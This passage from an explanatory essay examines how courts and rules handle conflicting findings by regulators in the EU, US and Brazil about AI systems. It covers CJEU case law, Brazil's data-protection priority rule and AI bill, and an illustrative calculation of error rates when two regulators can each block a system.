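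Suppose the FTC sues the maker of the symptom checker over the claim that the app "finds heart attacks other apps miss", and a court finds the claim true. The FDA probably could not call the same claim false in a later case against that company. The federal government could still sue a competitor that makes a similar claim. Texas could also sue the first company, because the FTC does not represent Texas.

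### When two agencies read the law differently

Preclusion doesn't help if the agencies disagree about a statute and no court has yet ruled. For 40 years, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, and must respect any discretion Congress has given it.

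Suppose the FDA considers the symptom checker's website to be labelling and the FTC considers it to be advertising. Before 2024, a court might have accepted the FDA's reading of "labelling" because the FDA administers that statute. Now each agency can only try to persuade the judge. The change is smaller for statutes that several agencies share, because courts often did not defer to any one of them even under *Chevron*.

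*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review an agency's findings of fact. A court still generally asks whether the evidence reasonably supports the finding. If the FDA concluded that the symptom checker missed 3% of heart attacks and the FTC concluded that it missed 9%, separate courts could uphold both figures. American courts are therefore better equipped to resolve a disagreement between agencies about the law than one about how safe a system is.

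### A Hungarian shareholder and his recording

Under EU privacy law, a person can complain to the privacy authority, sue the company, or do both. The Court of Justice of the European Union's 2023 judgment in *BE v Nemzeti Adatvedelmi es Informacioszabadsag Hatosag* (C-132/21) shows that the authority and a court can reach conflicting findings when a person does both.

A shareholder, BE, asked questions at a company's general meeting in April 2019 and later requested the sound recording. The company gave him only the parts in which he spoke. He asked Hungary's privacy authority to order the company to release the recording, including the answers to his questions, but the authority refused. He challenged that refusal in one Budapest court and sued the company in another. The second court ruled in a final judgment that the company had infringed his right to access his data.

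Under Hungarian law, that judgment did not bind the court reviewing the authority's refusal. The reviewing court worried that a privacy authority could hardly be independent if it had to follow a civil court. It asked the CJEU whether the authority's view should take priority, or whether the authority and the civil court could each reach their own conclusion.

The CJEU answered that the GDPR gives neither proceeding priority. It added that a court reviewing a privacy authority's decision should be able to examine every relevant question of fact and law, so the authority's finding does not bind that court either. The Court acknowledged that the two proceedings could produce contradictory results, which would create legal uncertainty and weaken people's protection. It left member states to write rules on how the remedies fit together, which must ensure that the GDPR is applied consistently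 and effectively.

The ruling helps explain why the Cologne court could use the Irish authority's position on Meta's AI training as support without being bound by it. It also means an applicant rejected by the hiring assistant could lose before the Spanish privacy authority and still win against the company in a Spanish court, unless Spanish law coordinates the two proceedings.

Some states have found it difficult to coordinate courts and regulators. An Austrian doctor sued a rating website to have her data deleted and also complained to the privacy authority, which rejected her complaint because the court case was pending. On 18 June 2026, the CJEU held in case C-414/24 that an authority may not reject a complaint for that reason alone. If the national court later dismissed the case on a technicality, the deadline for a new complaint might have passed and nobody would have examined the claim.

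The authority could instead pause its own case and take the court's final ruling into account. But Fritz and Duschnig (2026), in *Parallel, not exclusive*, doubt that Austrian law currently allows this. Its general rules let an authority wait when another body must decide a preliminary question, but here both bodies are deciding the main question.

Ireland's privacy authority has told people that it may have to "suspend or conclude" an examination that would interfere with a court case, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Parallel remedies under the GDPR*. Suspending an examination fits the new ruling, but ending one just because a court case is pending probably does not.

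### Why competition findings bind damages courts

EU competition law has a firmer rule. Under Article 9 of Directive 2014/104, once a national competition authority's infringement decision is final, courts in the same country must treat the infringement as proved when a victim claims damages. In other member states, the decision is at least *prima facie* evidence, which supports the claim unless the company rebuts it. No national court may contradict a decision by the European Commission.

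The main reason for treating a competition authority's finding as settled is that a customer who overpaid because of a secret cartel rarely has the emails that prove the cartel existed, while the authority has already collected them. The company can also challenge the decision in court before it becomes final. The customer still has to prove that the cartel caused a loss, and how large the loss was.

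Article 9 covers only findings of infringement. If an authority investigates a company and closes the case, a victim can still try to prove an infringement in court.

Under this rule, a privacy finding may carry more weight in a civil court if it comes from a competition authority than if it comes from a privacy authority. Suppose the Spanish competition authority finds that a dominant chatbot maker abused its position through data terms that break the GDPR. Once that decision is final, a Spanish court hearing a competition damages claim must accept that the abuse occurred, even if it reads the GDPR differently. If the Spanish privacy authority found the same breach and a user sued for damages under the GDPR, EU law would not require the court to follow that finding.

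The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 9, so it does not make a market surveillance authority's ban conclusive in a damages claim.

### The body that made the real decision

Sometimes two authorities produce a decision together, and the company has to work out which court to go to. To settle this, the CJEU looks at which authority could determine the result.

*Berlusconi* (C-219/17) concerned the former Italian prime minister's stake of about 30% in the financial company Mediolanum, which he held through his company Fininvest. After his conviction for tax fraud, he no longer met the reputation requirement for a holding that large. Italy's Council of State annulled a Bank of Italy decision against him in March 2016, as Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-512/22 P Fininvest v ECB and Others* recounts. But Mediolanum had by then merged into its subsidiary, Banca Mediolanum, and the Bank of Italy and the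 European Central Bank (ECB) treated the merger as a new acquisition. The ECB opposed the acquisition, as the Bank of Italy had proposed.

Berlusconi and Fininvest challenged the ECB's decision in the EU's General Court. They also asked Italian courts to annul the Bank of Italy's preparatory work (Leiden Law Blog, *Berlusconi v Bank of Italy*). The CJEU ruled that only the EU courts could decide whether defects in that work made the ECB's decision unlawful (press release, *The Court of Justice alone has jurisdiction to determine whether the legality*, 2018). The Bank of Italy's proposal did not bind the ECB, a point the Court's Advocate General had also relied on (Tripoteau, *Advocate General clarifies competence of EU jurisdictions over control of certain forms*).

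Berlusconi had only one route to court, even for his argument that the proposal disregarded the Council of State's final judgment. He still had a remedy, since the CJEU eventually annulled the ECB's decision.

The order was reversed in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), where an EU body decided first and a national authority then issued the final decision. Ireland's privacy authority had proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for telling people too little about how it used their data. Other authorities objected, and in July 2021 the Board required the Irish authority to find more breaches and increase the fine. The final fine was €225 million, according to PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*.

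WhatsApp challenged the Irish decision in the Irish courts and the EDPB's decision in the General Court. In December 2022 the General Court dismissed the challenge to the EDPB's decision because it considered that decision only a step towards the Irish one. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, holding that the EDPB had given its definitive answer on the disputed points and that the Irish regulator could not change it. According to the Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), it made little difference that the Irish regulator still set the exact fine and decided the points to which nobody had objected.

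WhatsApp has won the right to challenge the EDPB's decision, but the CJEU did not rule on whether that decision was correct. It sent the case back to the General Court, where PPC Land expects complex data protection cases to take 18 to 36 months.

The rulings leave the following division, together with *Borelli* (C-97/91), a 1992 case about a refused EU subsidy:

| Case | Who determined the result | Which court reviews it |
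|---|---|---|
| *Borelli* | A national authority, whose refusal the Commission had to follow | National courts |
| *Berlusconi* | The ECB, which was free to reject the national proposal | EU courts, including any defects in the national proposal |
| *WhatsApp* | The EDPB on the disputed points, Ireland on the rest | EU courts for the EDPB's decision, Irish courts for the Irish one |

Pingen (2026), in *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions*, considers that the CJEU's ruling strengthens judicial review of the GDPR's shared system of enforcement. The ruling also means two sets of proceedings over one fine. The CJEU addressed the risk of conflicting judgments through the duty of sincere cooperation. If a national case depends on whether an EU body's decision is valid, the national court should wait for the EU courts to rule or refer the question to the CJEU.

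A company that can challenge an EU decision directly also has to meet a deadline. WhatsApp had two months from the day the EDPB published its decision online, and filed one day before the deadline. Under the CJEU's 1994 *TWD* ruling, a company that clearly could have brought a direct challenge but missed the deadline cannot later dispute the EU decision's validity in a national court.

### A Dutch ban that rests on an AI Office decision

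Suppose the licensed model in the Spanish company's hiring assistant comes from an American developer. The AI Office decides that the developer breached the AI Act by giving customers false information about the model's limits. The Dutch market surveillance authority then bans the assistant, mainly because the Spanish company relied on that information when it tested for bias.

The developer can challenge the AI Office's decision in the General Court, because the Office is part of the Commission and addressed the decision to the developer. The Spanish company probably cannot, because the Dutch authority made the choice that harmed it. The AI Office's decision did not require the Netherlands to ban anything.

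The company would therefore go to a Dutch court. That court could annul the ban if, for example, the authority had not given the company a proper hearing, or if a warning to employers would have been enough. The AI Office's decision about the model would remain in force.

The case becomes harder if the company's only good argument is that the AI Office was wrong about the model. In *Foto-Frost* (1987), the CJEU held that national courts cannot declare an EU body's decision invalid. A Dutch court with serious doubts would have to ask the CJEU whether the decision is valid, or wait for the General Court to rule if the developer had already sued. The assistant could stay off the Dutch market for years in the meantime, unless the court suspended the ban.

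The result would differ if Spain had objected to the Dutch ban and the Commission had upheld the ban under Article 81 of the AI Act. Spain would then have to restrict the system too. This is close to *WhatsApp*, because an EU body would have determined the result and a national authority would have to carry it out. Article 81 requires only "appropriate" restrictions, so Spain would have some choice about the details, but Ireland also had some choice about the size of WhatsApp's fine.

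The company could therefore probably challenge the Commission's decision directly, and would be unwise to let the two-month deadline pass while it concentrated on the Spanish courts. If it won, Spain would no longer have to restrict the assistant on the basis of that decision. The Dutch authority imposed its ban before the Commission became involved, so that ban would remain until the Commission rejected it, the Dutch authority withdrew it or a Dutch court annulled it.

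## What rule should settle conflicting safety judgments?

No single rule suits every disagreement between regulators. A regulator should usually accept another's finding on a measured fact, or on a question the other understands much better. If the two apply different legal standards, neither should have to accept the other's conclusion. A regulator that copies another's findings also can no longer catch the other's mistakes.

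### Six candidate rules

Legislators have at least six rules to choose from, and a version of each already exists:

| Rule | Existing version |
|---|---|
| One exclusive authority decides | The European Commission, for the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models |
| A lead authority decides, others may object, and a tie-breaker settles disputes | The GDPR's system for cross-border cases |
| Each authority's finding binds within its own expertise | Brazil's priority rule for personal data |
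| The first finding stands unless someone rebuts it | The EU's presumption between market surveillance authorities |
| Any authority may block | EU product law, under which a product must satisfy every law that applies to it |
| A common appeal body decides | The courts, for most disputes |

An exclusive authority gives the company one answer and the public one body to hold responsible. The best argument against it is that no single authority knows enough to regulate every use of AI. In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion on Brazil's AI bill, Palma (2025) points out that AI helps to monitor dams, analyse clinical tests and control motorway traffic. She thinks no single "super agency" could have the expertise and budget to regulate all of these well. She also sees a considerable risk of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates.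 A merger might not end the disagreements either, since the agency's privacy and safety staff could still differ over the symptom checker, and outsiders would be less likely to hear about it.

Having a lead authority avoids duplicate investigations and still lets the others object. This arrangement works badly if the lead is slow, and it needs a tie-breaker that can compare the competing views. The EDPB can choose between two readings of the GDPR, but it has no obvious way to weigh a privacy breach against a missed heart attack. *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen, 2014) discusses two looser versions from American financial regulation, "either-or enforcement" and "mother-may-I". As the names suggest, either agency can bring the case under the first, while an agency has to ask first under the second.

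If the second authority presumes the first finding is right, it doesn't have to repeat the work, but it can still disagree if it has done its own. However, this rewards speed, and the first authority to decide may have looked least carefully. If the presumption also covered findings that a system is safe, a company could start with the most lenient authority. Palma warns of a similar problem in Brazil's bill, which would let several authorities write their own rules for regulatory sandboxes. Companies might then pick the authority with the best terms. The EU's presumption largely avoids this problem because it applies only to findings against a product.

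If any one regulator can block an AI system, a dangerous system has to get past all of them. But the most cautious regulator then sets the limit for everyone, even on questions it understands poorly. This rule also doesn't help a company when one regulator tells it to keep its records and another tells it to erase them.

A common appeal body could hear both sides and end the dispute, but it would have to do work that normally belongs to courts and legislators. So would the stronger forum that a House of Lords committee wanted for Britain's digital regulators. Palma supports a modest version for Brazil, in which a regulator could appeal against another's rules if they intruded on its own field. The appeal would suspend those rules. If the authority that wrote them rejected the appeal, the dispute could go to a federal chamber, such as one that mediates between public bodies. This may work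 for general rules, but an appeal that suspended a safety ban would allow the system back on sale until the dispute was settled.

Brazil's experience with joint decisions is discouraging. Since 2021, its administrative procedure law has let three or more public bodies make a "coordinated decision", but Palma knew of no case in which they had. She cites scholars who blame the three-body minimum and the exclusion of penalty cases.

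### Brazil's priority rule

Making each authority's finding binding in its own field seems like a natural compromise if the boundaries between fields are clear. Those boundaries can be hard to identify, as with Brazil's data protection law.

Article 55-K of Brazil's data protection law gives the national data protection agency, the ANPD, the exclusive power to impose the law's penalties (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018*, 2018). Under the same article, the ANPD's powers "shall prevail, as regards the protection of personal data", over the related powers of other public bodies (translation from LGPD Brazil, *Article 55-K*). Congress amended other parts of the law in February 2026 but did not change this article.

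Suppose the symptom checker is on sale in Brazil. The health regulator, Anvisa, wants the company to keep users' conversations for five years so that it can trace wrong advice, while the ANPD wants the company to delete them after a month. Article 55-K gives the ANPD priority if the dispute is about protecting personal data, but Anvisa could reply that it is about protecting patients. Another article makes the ANPD's interpretation of the law, and of its own powers, final within the administration. This settles the dispute quickly, but it means that the ANPD, one of the parties, can largely decide how far its own priority extends, unless a court disagrees.

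The ANPD must consult other regulators, though this doesn't give Anvisa a veto. It must coordinate with the regulators of particular sectors and run a permanent forum with them. Before imposing one of its heaviest penalties, such as banning a company from processing data, it must hear any other regulator with power to penalise the company, and it must already have used a lighter penalty, such as a fine, in the same case.

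Brazil may coordinate its AI regulators rather than rank them. In the version of the bill that Palma analysed, the ANPD would coordinate a national system of AI regulators without being their superior. It would write general rules that bind the whole system, and the sector regulators would write the specific ones. The ANPD would fully regulate only industries that had no regulator of their own. Palma worries that it might be unable to do even this, leaving some industries regulated only on paper. Under this arrangement, the ANPD would prevail over Anvisa on the symptom checker's data but not on whether its medical advice was safe.

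The bill also leaves a conflict unresolved. It would let the ANPD change an AI system's risk classification "in collaboration" with sector regulators, but it doesn't define collaboration. Palma interprets the term as giving those regulators a chance to comment and recommends defining it to make clear that their comments do not bind the ANPD.

None of this was law by October. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). The lower house then postponed its vote until after this year's elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, July 2026). On 1 October, the bill was still in the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

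### Why have two regulators at all?

Some scholars see benefits in overlap between regulators, which priority rules treat as a problem. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts. His example was a car with two separate brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, independently of the other, both fail together only one time in a hundred.

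Comparing a second regulator to a spare brake circuit makes the regulator look slightly better than it is, because a second regulator can ban a safe system, while a spare brake circuit hardly ever stops a car that should be moving.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in 2006 that legislators may give two agencies the same task so that the agencies compete and reveal information about each other. This can backfire if each agency assumes the other is doing the difficult work.

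In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) call coordination between agencies one of the great challenges of modern governance. They focus more on managing overlap than on abolishing it, through tools such as duties to consult, formal agreements and joint rules. According to a review on the law website Jotwell, they also cover theories of why legislators create overlap, including models in which Congress benefits strategically from it. If legislators sometimes want two opinions, a rule that makes one agency always follow the other defeats their purpose.

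### How much is a second opinion worth?

An example with invented figures illustrates the downside of such a rule. Suppose two regulators test the same AI systems against the same safety standard. Each misses 20% of the unsafe systems and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, and their errors are independent.

If either regulator can block a system, an unsafe one passes only when both miss it. Each misses 20% of unsafe systems, so 4% pass. A safe system also needs approval from both. Each clears 90% of safe systems, so 81% pass and 19% are blocked.

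If both regulators must agree to block a system, they stop only the unsafe systems that both catch, which is 80% of 80%, or 64%. The other 36% pass. They block a safe system only when both wrongly flag it, which happens 1% of the time. If the second regulator copies the first, they let through 20% of unsafe systems and block 10% of safe ones, the same as with one regulator.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe:

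| Rule | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either can block | 4% (4 systems) | 19% (171 systems) |
| Both must agree to block | 36% (36 systems) | 1% (9 systems) |
| The second copies the first | 20% (20 systems) | 10% (90 systems) |
| Either can block, but half of each one's errors come from shared tests | 11% (11 systems) | 15% (133 systems) |

Compared with copying, letting either regulator block stops 16 more unsafe systems and blocks 81 more safe ones, or about five safe systems for each unsafe one. Requiring both to agree to block stops 16 fewer unsafe systems and blocks 81 fewer safe ones. So either regulator should be able to block if releasing an unsafe system is more than about five times as bad as blocking a safe one. Otherwise, both should have to agree. Copying is never the most accurate option here, but the second regulator doesn't have to test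 anything, which may matter a lot to an authority with few staff.

When unsafe systems are rare, a second veto blocks more safe systems for each additional unsafe one it catches. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems were unsafe, letting either regulator block a system would stop about 56 more safe systems for each additional unsafe one. Real error rates are hard to know, since an unsafe system that every regulator missed may never be discovered.

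The last row of the table covers regulators that share test evidence but reach their own conclusions. In this hypothetical case, a flaw in the shared tests makes both regulators miss the same 10% of unsafe systems and wrongly flag the same 5% of safe ones. Each regulator also makes enough separate mistakes to bring its totals to 20% of unsafe systems missed and 10% of safe systems wrongly flagged, as before. Nearly three times as many unsafe systems now pass as with independent errors. Sharing evidence therefore removes part of the independent check, although it also means that fewer safe systems are wrongly flagged overall.

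Closer cooperation can make regulators' safety findings less independent. But Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, probably rightly, that the authorities enforcing the Act need to learn quickly from one another because AI is changing so fast and the Act leaves so much uncertain. If pooling their money let two regulators buy much better tests, each might miss so few unsafe systems that the lost independence would hardly matter. They could also keep some independence by each running a few tests of its own and writing down a preliminary view before comparing results.

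### When to defer

Deference makes most sense for measured facts. If the Dutch authority has held 1,000 test conversations with the symptom checker and found 30 wrong doses, the Spanish authority gains little by recounting the errors in those transcripts, though it might learn a good deal from 1,000 new conversations in Spanish. It should also be able to see how the Dutch authority chose its questions, because badly chosen questions can make even a precise error rate misleading.

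Specialist expertise is another good reason to defer, because a poor second opinion mostly adds false alarms. Suppose a privacy authority with no medical staff judged the symptom checker and similar products for itself, and it missed 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones. If it could block products alongside one of the regulators in the calculation, the number of unsafe systems that passed would fall only from 20 to 16, while the number of safe systems blocked would rise from 90 to 333.

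But it isn't always clear who the expert is. As Lewis and colleagues explain, the AI Act sets technical requirements that do not depend on the sector, but the EU enforces its product rules sector by sector. An authority may therefore understand lifts much better than machine learning. Lewis and colleagues list how market surveillance authorities' powers interact with those of other bodies, such as notified bodies, as an open question. A rule of deferring to the expert would have to specify which authority decides which question. For the symptom checker, the medical-device authority could make the final decision on which symptoms should count as a possible heart attack, and an AI specialist on whether the training data covered enough women.

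Deference does not make sense when regulators apply different legal standards, as an AI authority and an equality body do when they examine the hiring assistant. The error calculation doesn't apply to them because it only works when both regulators are trying to answer the same question. If the equality body adopted the accuracy finding as its own conclusion, it would save some work, but nobody would have checked for discrimination.

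The difficult cases arise when two authorities apply the same law and agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. More testing will not settle that disagreement, and neither authority has special expertise in how cautious society should be. If the product needs a single decision across several countries, the best option seems to be a lead authority with a tie-breaker, which ideally would have to explain its choice publicly.

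### Urgent cases

Any of these arrangements can take months, and people may get hurt in the meantime. In an emergency, it makes sense to let any authority with power over the system block it temporarily, even if another authority will make the final decision. A wrongful block does less damage if it ends after a few weeks, so blocking the 171 safe systems in the table would matter less. The GDPR's three-month urgent measures already work roughly this way.

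A temporary block still needs a deadline and a reason. Someone who uses the symptom checker at night because there is no doctor nearby may get no advice while it is off the market. Without a deadline, the authority that blocked the system would have little incentive to finish its investigation, and the block could become permanent.

### When a finding goes out of date

A finding describes one version of a system, based on the evidence available at the time. Suppose the Dutch authority clears version 3 of the symptom checker in March and the company releases version 4 in June. A rule that made the clearance binding would protect a product nobody had examined. Brazil's bill addresses this problem for companies' own impact assessments. Palma explains that companies would have to update these at least whenever they changed a system significantly.

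A clearance should stop being binding as soon as an update might affect safety, but a finding of danger should continue to apply until the company or another authority shows that the update fixed the problem. Otherwise, if the Dutch authority had found version 3 dangerous, the company could escape the ban by changing a few lines of code.

New evidence raises a similar question even when the system has not been updated. If hospitals report a series of missed heart attacks after the Dutch clearance, the Spanish authority should be free to act on those reports. A binding rule could require it to cite evidence that the Dutch authority did not have. That would stop authorities from reopening disputes merely because they dislike the result, while letting them respond to what users discover. But the exception has to cover new tests as well as new incidents, so that an authority can reconsider before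 someone gets hurt.

Safety findings are even less durable for AI agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money. With better models and oversight tools, the system did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the headquarters of *The Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

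A regulator that had tested the improved agent only at Anthropic might have cleared it in good faith, and the clearance would have been misleading even without an update to the agent. A finding should therefore state which version of the agent the authority tested and in what setting. An authority that encounters the same agent in another setting should be free to test it again.
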